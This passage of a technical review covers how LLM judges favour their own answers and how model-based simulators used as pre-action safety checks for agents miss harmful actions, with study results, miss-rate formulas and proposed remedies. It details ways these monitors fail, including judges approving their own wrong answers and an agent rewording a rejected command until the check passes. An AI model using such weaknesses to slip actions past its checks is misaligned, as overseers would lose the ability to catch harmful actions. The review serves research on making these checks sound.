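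The judges in this study favoured their students' writing even though they were no better than chance at recognising it. Part of this bias came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was weakest on mathematics and other questions with a definite answer.

More recent models differ in whether they favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. They measured how often each model chose its own answer whichever order the two were shown in. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer by another model in similar pairs that did not include its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan,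 chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a difference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, so it favoured other models by 23 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had differences near zero.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers were equally good. The two models' judgments correlated only moderately (0.66), and any preferences they share would affect the results. On deliberately difficult cases, their sorting matched that of human experts about 80% of the time. A score near zero can also mean that a judge is useless. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer when the order of the answers was switched, so it had no preference to measure.

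### The dispute over self-preference

A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better. This is hard to rule out in a study of news summaries, which have no answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, programming and factual questions, whose answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

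Strong judges often chose their own answers, and those answers were usually correct. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, and Llama 3.3 70B was right about 95% of the time. On the programming and factual questions, the figures for these two judges were between 81% and 89%.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against another model's correct one, however, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger judges generally favored their own wrong answers more often than weaker ones did. Writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency, but by less on factual questions, where the judge may lack the fact that would change its verdict.

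This may also explain why researchers disagree about large models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compared judges' verdicts with reference judgements, found less self-preference in larger models than in smaller ones, while Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were often no less biased. A model that is wrong 10% of the time and favours its own answer in 80% of those cases makes 8 bad choices in 100. One that is wrong 40% of the time and favours its own answer in half of those cases makes 20. The stronger model therefore makes fewer bad choices overall, even though it is worse at judging its own errors. For a pre-action check, how a model judges its own errors matters more, because the miss rate counts only the cases in which the agent is wrong.

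Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues raised a different objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). A judge that could not answer a question is also poorly equipped to grade answers to it, and it might choose wrong answers no matter who wrote them. To test this, they took each case where a judge had given a worse answer than its opponent, replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to that opponent, and had the judge vote again. They counted as self-preference only the judge's support for its own answer beyond what it gave the substitute.

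Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, with more than 37,000 comparisons. On average, the substitute accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The lay summary of the conference version of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the 89.6% as a share of reported cases, so it is best treated as a rough guide. In the table of selected results, the first column of figures is the average probability the judge gave to its own worse answer, and the second is calculated from the difference that Roytburg and colleagues report.

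| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62% | 43% | +19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65% | 42% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, factual questions | 19% | 31% | −13 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21% | 25% | −4 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 points |

The result reversed on news summaries, where the debate began. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own weak summary than one from another source. But on factual questions, 7 of the 11 judges kept a significant preference for their own wrong answers, and the effect was largest in some of the biggest models. Roytburg and colleagues also found that written reasoning reduced the bias less reliably than Chen and colleagues had reported, and tended to increase it on factual questions.

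Roytburg and colleagues make a good case that early studies overstated self-preference, but their correction is much less reassuring about the reliability of checks than about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave 43% of its vote to wrong answers it had not written, even with the correct answer beside them. Some of those substitutes probably contained the same wrong option Qwen had chosen, in which case the judge was agreeing with a shared mistake. The substitute test subtracts that agreement because it doesn't depend on authorship, but a wrong approval does the same harm whatever caused it.

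### From judges to simulators

A judge grades finished text, whereas a simulator writes the result that is then assessed. In the accounts example, any fair judge would have approved the deletion of the ten accounts that the simulator made up, so removing all bias from the verdict would not have saved the backup.

Self-preference is the least relevant of the three effects because the simulator does not compare the agent's work with another model's, and a shell command has little of the style that carried the bias in *Preference Leakage*. Self-preference could still matter when a model ranks several candidate actions, or when a separate judge reads a prediction written by its own model family. Even then, the bias may favor or count against a model's own output, since about half of the models Yang and colleagues tested preferred other models' answers.

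False acceptance is a closer comparison, because accepting a wrong answer and approving a wrong assumption are the same kind of failure. The instructions differ, though. A verifier is asked whether an answer is right, which at least prompts it to look for errors, while a simulator is asked what happens next and may never check whether the agent's assumption is true. However, working out the consequences can bring in knowledge that a simple verdict would not. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so the 71% in *Verification Mirage* is not an estimate of a simulator's miss rate.

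Correlated errors carry over most directly, because the models in those studies answered separately, much as a simulator does when it fills in a table that neither it nor the agent has read. Even so, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer is only one ingredient of the miss rate. Let $q$ be the chance that the simulator's guess is wrong when the agent's is wrong, $g$ the chance that two wrong guesses are the same, and $a$ the chance that a different wrong guess still leads to approval. If the simulator always objects when it guesses correctly and always approves when it makes the agent's guess, then

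$$m = q\,[\,g + (1-g)\,a\,].$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.7, $a$ is 0.5, and $g$ is 0.60, the average that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. The miss rate is then 0.56. If the agent and simulator come from different developers, $g$ falls by 2.2 points according to the Helm data, and the miss rate falls only to 0.55. If they differ in both developer and architecture, the larger Hugging Face values give a miss rate of 0.51. A simulator from another family could help much more if it also lowered $q$ by being right in cases where the agent is wrong, since halving $q$ halves the miss rate. The similarity results from Lu and colleagues give some reason to expect a lower $q$, but only if the simulator actually answers differently from the agent.

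Applying these findings to an agent and its simulator requires an inference, because the studies measured shared mistakes about things that are written down somewhere, such as chemistry and law, or visible in an image. The contents of a private database are in neither model's training data, so both models have to rely on their priors, which could make them agree more often than they do on an exam. They could also agree less often, because a question about a database isn't limited to four options and so has many more possible wrong answers. When models invented package names, for example, the names were mostly different.

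## What tests of simulated checks have shown

Several teams have compared agents that simulate actions before taking them with agents that simply act. Unlike the studies of judges and verifiers, these experiments test simulators directly. However, they mostly report how many tasks the agents completed, which depends on much more than the miss rate. For example, an agent may still fail after the simulator correctly rejects an action, because the agent can't think of a better one.

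### A simulated checkout

*From Word to World* reports the experiment closest to a pre-action check. In WebShop, the imitation online shop, buying a product ends the task, so the agent cannot undo a bad purchase. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout before buying. If the simulator predicted that the purchase would complete the task, the agent bought the product. Otherwise it kept shopping and could check again, up to a set number of times. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed.

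| Agent | No check | Up to 2 checks | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
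| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

The test set has only 200 shopping tasks, so chance can move a success rate by about three points, and many of the individual gains are no larger than that. But all seven agents did better with the check at every setting, which would be unlikely if the check had no effect.

More checks did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with four checks and lost most of the gain with 50. Li and colleagues attribute this to each check adding to the history and so changing what the agent does next. After many checks, the agent may behave in ways that the simulator predicts less well.

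The agents came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the team built its simulators from small Qwen and Llama models, so no agent shared a developer with its simulator. The simulator had a looser connection to GPT-4o, because it learned how the shop responds from runs in which GPT-4o was the shopper. It learned the shop's real replies, not GPT-4o's expectations, so this training would not have taught it GPT-4o's wrong assumptions. But it saw few examples of what happens after actions GPT-4o rarely takes. GPT-4o's steady improvement with more checks fits this, although GPT-4 Turbo gained more from two checks than GPT-4o did from 50.

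Without the check, GPT-4o failed 70.6% of the tasks, and with up to 50 checks it failed 63.3%, so the check prevented about one failure in ten. Four checks had about the same effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures don't give the miss rate, because an agent can respond to a correct objection by choosing another wrong product. The experiment is also a weak test of hidden state, because an agent has usually read the product page by the time it reaches the checkout, so the simulator has much of the information it needs.

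### Web agents that simulate with their own model

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested WebDreamer, a system in which the agent and the simulator are the same model. GPT-4o proposes several actions on a web page and drops the irrelevant ones. It then describes how the page would change after each remaining action and rates each imagined outcome as complete, on track or incorrect. The agent takes the action with the highest average rating.

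The team also replaced GPT-4o as the simulator but kept it as the scorer. The table gives success rates on 233 tasks in copies of three websites (VisualWebArena) and on two sets of tasks on real websites, one of 100 and one of 104.

| Simulator | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
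| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |

Simulating with the same model clearly helped. To test whether the simulation itself was responsible, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions without imagining their results. On the shopping tasks, this produced only a small part of the improvement. Describing the consequences apparently made GPT-4o use knowledge that it did not use when rating the actions directly.

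Dreamer-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained to predict changes to web pages. To create 3.1 million training examples, a program took random actions on real pages, and Qwen2-VL-72B described the difference between the screenshots before and after each action. The training raised success by four to five points on each set of tasks and brought the small model close to GPT-4o. On the two sets that used real websites, results with Dreamer-7B and GPT-4o differed by two tasks out of 100 and one out of 104.

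The simulator from another family did no better than the agent's own model, but it was much smaller, so its weaker predictions could have offset any benefit from its different priors in the totals. WebDreamer also ranks candidate actions, whereas a pre-action check approves or blocks a single action. If a wrong assumption makes every candidate look equally good, the ranking stays the same, but the check would approve them all.

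WebDreamer worked best when it simulated a single step. With two or three steps, it still beat the agent that did not simulate, but by less. In these longer simulations, GPT-4o also had to choose the next action on the page it had imagined, and it tended to choose helpful-looking actions that the page did not offer. A wrong click could then appear to lead to the right button. The imagined futures all looked fairly good, so the ratings no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

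Trying actions on the copied websites worked better than any of these simulators. An agent that explored the sites and backtracked from mistakes completed 26.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, though it took about three times as many steps as an agent that acted without exploring first. This method is practical only where the agent can reset the site.

### Plans that succeeded only in simulation

A simulator can be far too optimistic even when it is unrelated to the agent. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested simulators on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders are then carried out at once. The game engine, a program that applies the rules, can work out the true result of any set of orders. The other players' orders are the hidden state.

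The agent was DipNet, a program that learned to play by imitating people and is not a language model. The simulators were two small Qwen3 models and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. The team fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on records from the same collection of human games that DipNet learned from, but only prompted the OpenAI models.

DipNet played ten phases inside a simulator from each of 500 starting positions. The team then replayed DipNet's orders in the engine, where the opponents could respond to the real board. A game counted as a success if DipNet finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with (supply centres are the territories players compete for). DipNet succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played directly in the engine.

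| Simulator | Others' orders hidden: in simulation | Others' orders hidden: replayed | Others' orders supplied: in simulation | Others' orders supplied: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

When the simulators had to guess the other players' orders, three of the four showed plans succeeding about twice as often as they did in the real game. The simulated opponents were evidently easier to beat than the real ones, just as simulated customers are easier to serve than real people. Giving the simulators the other players' orders removed most of this overestimate. GPT-6 Luna's 18.2% is low because it often failed to keep a valid board through all ten phases.

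Replaying a plan is a harsher test than checking each action before taking it. DipNet could not change its replayed orders when the real board turned out differently, whereas an agent that checks each action sees its real result before choosing the next. The fall from 65% to about 41% is therefore larger than the drop a single wrong prediction would cause.

The optimism also affected choices between actions. In another test, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders, a simulator predicted the board after each, and DipNet played the set with the best predicted result. When the simulator was given the other players' orders, more options led to better play, and a Qwen3-1.7B model with more training did almost as well as the engine. When those orders were hidden, extra options barely improved play, even though the predicted gain kept rising with the number of options.

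A longer list of actions is more likely to include one that the simulator overrates, and the agent then picks that action. An agent that keeps rewriting a rejected command until it passes the check runs a similar risk.

A simulator used to compare two actions may also invent different hidden state for each. Ni and colleagues took recorded games between people and changed one player's orders in ways that did not affect the next board. Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 60% of these cases when it had to invent the other players' orders, compared with 29% when it was given them. In the accounts example, a simulator might likewise test two versions of the delete command on different invented tables, making one version look safer only because the tables differ.

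### When the simulator is always right

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found that most agents did worse when they had access to an exact simulator. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so it relied on no assumptions that the agent might share. An agent could try an action in the copy before deciding what to do in the original.

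When the models had access to the copy, the average success rate fell for six of the nine, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for two. Llama 4 Maverick's fell the most, from 35% to 27%. The largest gain on a single task was GPT-5's on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%.

Agents often did not use the simulator. GPT-5 consulted it in 21% of cases and GPT-4o in 18%, although Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in more than 99%. When Qian and colleagues told the agents to simulate before every real action, average performance fell on all four tasks.

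The agents' records showed them repeating the same actions, planning repeatedly without making progress, and misreading the simulation's results. Runs with more simulations tended to end worse, though this may be partly because agents simulate more in harder situations. Part of the loss may also come from the paper's test procedure, which counts simulated and real actions towards the same step limit, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real actions left.

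None of these failures involves assumptions shared by the agent and the simulator. A gate that blocks actions automatically would prevent the agent from ignoring a warning, but the agent would still have to understand why its action was blocked and find a better one. An experiment that counts only completed tasks cannot distinguish these failures from mistakes that the simulator approved.

Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about images, using the video-generation model Wan2.1 as the simulator. The agent described a change, and Wan2.1 produced a picture of the result. Average accuracy barely changed. Agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess, and when the guess was wrong, a plausible picture that matched it could "lock in the error". In those cases, the mistake entered the simulation through the agent's request, as it could through a wrong plan in SafePred.

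### Changing the simulator while keeping the agent

To isolate the effect of a shared model family, researchers have to change the simulator while keeping the agent the same, but they often don't. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), for example, used one model as planner, actor and verifier in each condition so that differences between models would not affect its comparison of system designs. Li and colleagues note in their survey that papers rarely present the pairing of agent and simulator as a choice.

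Besides WebDreamer and the study by Zhao and colleagues, which paired a Qwen agent with simulators from Google and DeepSeek, at least three studies have changed the simulator. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a system that predicts when a research agent is about to commit too early. The agent was always GPT-4o. The table shows the precision and recall of its insights on DRBench, a set of research tasks. Precision is the share of reported insights that were correct, and recall is the share of expected insights that it found.

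| Simulator | Relation to the GPT-4o agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Different developer | 57.8% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Different developer | 58.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | Same model | 58.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same developer | 59.2% | 20.1% |

GPT-4o was a slightly better simulator than the two unrelated models, which suggests that sharing a model did not do a lot of harm here. A second set of tasks gave the same order. However, the whole range is less than two points, and according to the paper, the experiment did not measure the accuracy of individual predictions. All four simulators also received the same record of the research so far. If that record contained a wrong assumption, any of the simulators could have accepted it, regardless of who developed the model.

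*Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) kept Qwen3-8B as the agent in ALFWorld, the text-based household environment, and built simulators from several models. The choice of simulator mattered most without extra training. The agent had high success rates with simulators built on Qwen, its own model family, and on Llama, an unrelated one. Success peaked when the agent looked three steps ahead, whereas WebDreamer did best with one, so how far ahead an agent should look seems to depend on the environment.

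*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) comes closest to testing every combination of planning model and simulator. It paired more than one planning model with simulators that ran on GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small fine-tuned model, and scored the agents on completed tasks and tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 30 tool calls per task without a simulator and between one and eight with a simulator. This drop is not necessarily an improvement, because agents also use tool calls to read the real system. If the missing calls included such look-ups, simulation had replaced observations that could have corrected a wrong assumption.

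These three studies found no evidence that an agent's own model makes an especially bad simulator. They do not rule it out, because none measured how often a simulator approved an action that rested on a wrong assumption. No published experiment appears to have measured how a simulator's miss rate changes with its model family.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

Researchers could measure the effect of shared assumptions by pairing every agent with every simulator. If they took two models from each of three developers and used all six in both roles, they would have 36 pairings. Six would use the same model twice, six would use different models from the same developer, and 24 would use models from different developers.

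1. The researchers build tasks in disposable environments and plant an unusual fact in many of them, such as backup accounts with empty last-login fields. The agent can find the fact if it looks, but nothing forces it to look.
2. Each agent works until it proposes an action that would be hard to undo. The researchers save the proposal and the history, then run the action in a copy of the environment to see whether it does harm.
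3. Every simulator predicts the result of every saved proposal. The same fixed rule turns each prediction into an approval or an objection.
4. For agent $i$ and simulator $j$, the researchers calculate the miss rate:

$$m_{ij} = \frac{\text{harmful proposals by } i \text{ that } j \text{ approves}}{\text{all harmful proposals by } i}$$

The denominator includes only proposals that do harm because the agent assumed something false about the planted fact. If it included sound proposals, a careful agent would make every simulator look good. Because the proposals are saved, the agents' later behaviour, including the confusion that Qian and colleagues observed, could not affect the measurement.

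The researchers also need ordinary tasks, in which the agent's assumption is true, to measure the false alarm rate. Otherwise a simulator that objected to everything would get a perfect score. But the ordinary tasks must not be copies of the others with only the hidden fact changed, because the text would be the same for both versions and every simulator would approve them equally often. The visible details should make the hidden fact more or less likely, as they do in real systems. For example, a table called "infrastructure_users" is more likely to hold accounts for programs than one called "newsletter_signups".

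Some simulators approve more than others whatever the agent, so a single comparison can mislead. Take two models, A and B, with these invented miss rates:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.65 |

For agent A, replacing its own model with B lowers the miss rate by 20 points, which looks like a large benefit from using a different family. But simulator A also misses more of agent B's mistakes than simulator B does. If the effect of sharing a model is the same for both agents, it is

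$$\frac{(m_{AA} - m_{AB}) + (m_{BB} - m_{BA})}{2} = \frac{0.20 - 0.05}{2} = 0.075,$$

or 7.5 points. The other 12.5 points come from simulator A's general leniency. With more models, a regression can make the same separation and also allow for some mistakes being harder to detect than others, as the researchers did in *Verification Mirage*.

Two variations of the test would show why the simulator misses harmful actions. In the first, the simulator receives only the proposed command, without the agent's history. If the miss rate falls sharply, much of the agreement came from the agent's own account. In the second, the simulator receives the real rows or files, as Ni and colleagues supplied the other players' orders. It no longer has to infer the state, so any harmful actions it still approves result from errors in reasoning or dynamics.

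A developer could use the result to decide whether to switch simulators. If miss rates were high in every pairing, and only slightly higher when the agent and simulator came from the same model family, buying a simulator from another company would not solve the problem. If unrelated simulators missed far fewer mistakes at a similar false alarm rate, switching to one would be an easy improvement.

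To distinguish a miss rate of 0.80 from one of 0.70 by the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 290 wrong assumptions in each of two separate groups. An agent that goes wrong in 10% of ordinary tasks would have to attempt about 2,900 tasks for each group. If the planted facts mislead it half the time, about 580 are enough. Comparing two simulators on the same agent's mistakes should take fewer, because both receive the same proposals.

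## Ways to stop the simulator repeating the agent's assumption

Developers can improve a check without waiting for that experiment. The remedies differ mainly in how much new information they add. Some only change how the simulator uses what the agent has already seen, while others fetch facts from the real system. The table lists them in that order and shows what each would do in the account-deletion example.

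| Remedy | New information | Would it reveal the backup accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for several versions of the hidden state, or for a harmful one | None | No, but it may raise the possibility |
| Hide the agent's reasoning from the simulator | None | No |
| Use a different or specially trained simulator | General knowledge from other data | No, but it may raise the possibility |
| Have the simulator report what it does not know | None, but it can prompt the agent to look | Only if the agent then looks |
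| Read the real system | The actual rows | Yes |

### Asking for several versions, or for a harmful one

A developer can have the simulator write ten accounts tables instead of one, and block the command if it does harm in any of them. If the simulator puts program accounts in a share $q$ of the tables it writes, at least one of $n$ tables will contain them with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If the chance $q$ that a table includes a program account is 2%, ten tables have only an 18% chance of including at least one, and it takes 114 tables to reach 90%. If the simulator never generates program accounts, adding tables won't help, just as repeated runs cannot remove an error that the simulator always makes.

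*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also warns that sampled forecasts can miss unlikely states. The paper adds that forecasts may differ because the present state is uncertain or because the action has a random outcome, and that the forecasts alone do not show which.

It is more efficient to ask the simulator directly for a state in which the action does harm. ToolEmu, a simulated test environment from 2023, has an adversarial mode that does this. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) explains that each of ToolEmu's 144 test cases comes with notes on what the user's instruction leaves out and which actions would be risky. The emulator uses these notes to invent a situation in which a careless agent is likely to fail. For example, if a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access to a smart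 lock, the emulator could invent two people with that name.

A live check has no such notes, so the simulator has to find the danger itself. In the accounts example, asking it for a plausible table where the action does harm would probably produce one that includes accounts belonging to programs, because models' training data describes such accounts. The simulated table still would not show whether the real one contains any.

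An adversarial simulator can raise many false alarms, because almost any command does harm in some conceivable system. Suppose it misses only 10% of wrong assumptions but flags 60% of sound actions. If 100 of 1,000 actions rest on a wrong assumption, it flags 630 actions, and only 14% of those flags are correct. Its approvals are more reliable, since only 2.7% of the actions it approves rest on a wrong assumption.

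Whether the adversarial simulator is worth using depends on how much it costs to look at the real system. If a look costs \$90, the adversarial simulator costs an average of about \$68 per action, assuming the earlier prices (\$1 for a simulation and \$1,000 for a mistake) and a look after every objection. An ordinary simulator with a miss rate of 0.80 would cost \$87, and always looking would cost \$90. If a look costs \$10, always looking is cheaper, at \$10 per action compared with about \$17 for the adversarial simulator.

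A developer can make false alarms less of a nuisance by having the simulator say what the agent should check. If the simulator writes "This would do harm if any of these accounts belonged to a program", the agent knows to look up what the accounts are used for. If the simulator only objects, the agent may just reword the command.

### Hiding the agent's reasoning

The simulator needs the facts the agent has observed, but not the agent's interpretation of them. In the accounts example, a developer could pass on the column names, the count of empty fields and the command, but leave out the remark that an empty field means nobody ever used the account. This takes almost no effort, and it stops the simulator from simply repeating the agent's interpretation.

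The evidence for this idea comes from models that review finished work, and it is weaker than one might expect. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the session that produced the work or in a fresh one.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
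|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh session, with the work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines both columns, the only condition that the fresh session with just the work significantly beat was a second review in the same session. Song first reported that it also beat a single same-session review, but that advantage disappeared after Song excluded a run with unreliable records. Hiding the history did not raise the share of errors found, which is what matters most for a pre-action check.

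Song cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models, tested without extended reasoning, often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text that seemed to come from elsewhere. A simulator might likewise be more likely to question an assumption that seemed to come from elsewhere. But the image-reading models in *Verification Mirage* usually repeated their mistakes even when they could not see their first answer.

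Removing too much history can also cause errors. If the history omits the agent's recent switch from the test server to the live one, the simulator will predict the wrong result. Song's fresh-session reviewers found 13% of the errors that depended on where the work would be used, compared with 18% for reviewers in the original session. Song did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. A safer rule is to keep every real tool output and remove only what the agent wrote about it.

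Even then, the delete command includes accounts whose last-login field is empty, and their inclusion suggests that they are safe to delete. The simulator would have to infer why the fields are empty, and a model with the same prior as the agent would probably infer the same reason.

### Choosing a simulator with different knowledge

A simulator from a different model family can lower the miss rate if it is right in some of the cases where the agent is wrong. For example, it may have been trained on more text about database administration, which would make it more likely to include program accounts in the simulated table. The studies of exam questions suggest this benefit is limited, because capable models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer.

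Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much a different model adds as a reviewer, using the same 30 pieces of work. One fresh-session review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Part of the improvement may reflect GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, but the difference was not significant.

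GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of those that Claude missed. Some of the errors were evidently hard for both reviewers, and neither found 65 of the 150. These figures come from one pairing of runs, which was among the best for the mixed pair. A program matched the findings to the errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

A different model can also raise false alarms. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other model families sometimes flagged real features or tools as nonexistent, apparently because their training had not covered them. A simulator with older training data might likewise predict that a valid command will fail.

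*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) shows that using a reviewer from a different model family can even raise the miss rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts of approvals and rejections.

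| Reviewer | Wrong solutions approved | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong among approved | Wrong among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same model) | 15% | 35% | 17% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b (different family) | 44% | 2% | 29% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (different family, weak) | 96% | 0% | 47% | 100% (two cases) |

The same model gave more useful approvals than gpt-oss-20b but less useful objections. After one round of revision, accuracy rose from 52% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer and to 58% with self-review, though only the gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. A solver can revise its answer after an objection, but a harmful command that passes the check runs before it can be revised. The 44% in the first column would therefore be the more worrying number for a pre-action check.

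The comparison is somewhat unfair to gpt-oss-20b, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted them as approvals. It is also a small pilot on mathematics, where the solution itself contains the evidence of an error. Still, it shows that a developer should measure a simulator's misses and false alarms before switching to it, since choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee low rates of either.

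A simulator can also be trained on recorded transitions. Li and colleagues note in their survey of text simulators that a prompted model can predict only as well as its existing knowledge allows, while a trained one can learn how a particular system behaves. If the recordings came from the company's own database, a simulator could learn that programs there sign in by key and that their last-login fields stay empty.

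The simulator may need many such recordings. Li and colleagues found in *From Word to World* that accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs in the simple household and science environments. In the imitation shop it kept improving up to about 70,000 runs, and for general software tools it was still improving at 160,000.

The recordings also need to come from more than one kind of agent. If an agent always treats empty fields in the same way, its recordings will contain few examples of what happens when they are treated differently. When the team trained a simulator of the science environment only on GPT-4o's runs, plans that GPT-4o mini made inside it succeeded in the real environment about half as often as GPT-4o mini did when acting there directly. Training on recordings from four different agents raised this ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

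The training reward also matters. The survey describes BehR, which rewards a simulator when its prediction would lead an agent to the same next action as the real result would. A prediction can match the real text almost word for word and still omit the one detail that should change the decision, such as a single backup account in a table with hundreds of rows.

Giving the simulator written knowledge takes fewer resources than retraining it. The survey describes some systems that retrieve tutorials and others, such as WorldMind, that store rules learned from past failures. One WorldMind rule is "must hold a knife before slicing". A company could store a similar rule about accounts that sign in by key, but someone would have to discover the rule first, perhaps after a backup is lost.

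None of this gives the simulator facts found only in the current table. A better simulator can infer more from the clues it receives, such as the table's name. But if nothing it receives hints at the backup accounts, it will approve the command equally often whether or not the table contains them. Changing the simulator would then only raise or lower the approval rate in both cases.

### Having the simulator report what it does not know

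A simulator that cannot supply a missing fact can still report that it is missing. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is planning to change lanes but cannot see its blind spot. A simulator may show the lane change going smoothly because it assumes the blind spot is empty. A report that the blind spot is unobserved would instead give the car a reason to check before moving.

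The belief-based world model keeps a belief state, $b_t$, which gives the probability of each possible state at step $t$. The agent can use the model to simulate an action, as with other simulators, or query it about the present state without proposing an action.

Kumar and colleagues wrote the states and the update rules by hand for three text-based test environments. In the household environment, ALFWorld, the hidden fact is where an object is. The model begins by giving equal probability to every place where the game could have put the object. If the agent searches place $x$ and does not find it, the model updates as follows:

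$$b_{t+1}(x) = 0, \qquad b_{t+1}(r) = \frac{b_t(r)}{1 - b_t(x)} \quad \text{for every other place } r.$$

With seven possible cabinets, each starts with about a 14% chance of holding the object. If the agent searches one without finding it, the chance for each of the other six rises to about 17%. The agent can query the model for the object's location at any time without using up any of its limited steps, and the model returns a ranked list of places.

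The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two ways of prompting an agent. Some agents could ask about the present state, some had a simple simulator that predicted only whether an action was valid, and some had both. Agents with both did better than unaided agents in every case, and generally did best overall. Sonnet already solved most of the household and science tasks, so it gained little there, but it improved substantially in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of the map.

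Two further experiments show which part of the report helped. In one, the model kept a record of everything the agent had seen, but when asked about an unseen object, it returned only that the object had not been observed yet. This helped less than listing the places where the object could still be. In the other, objects were more likely to be in some places than in others. Agents given the probabilities finished about as many tasks as agents given only the list, but finished them sooner.

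This suggests that a simulator should admit that it doesn't know and also list the possibilities. For the accounts, a useful report would list what an empty field could mean, including that a program uses the account. Even a 10% chance that a program uses it would justify a short query before a deletion that could cost \$1,000 to repair.

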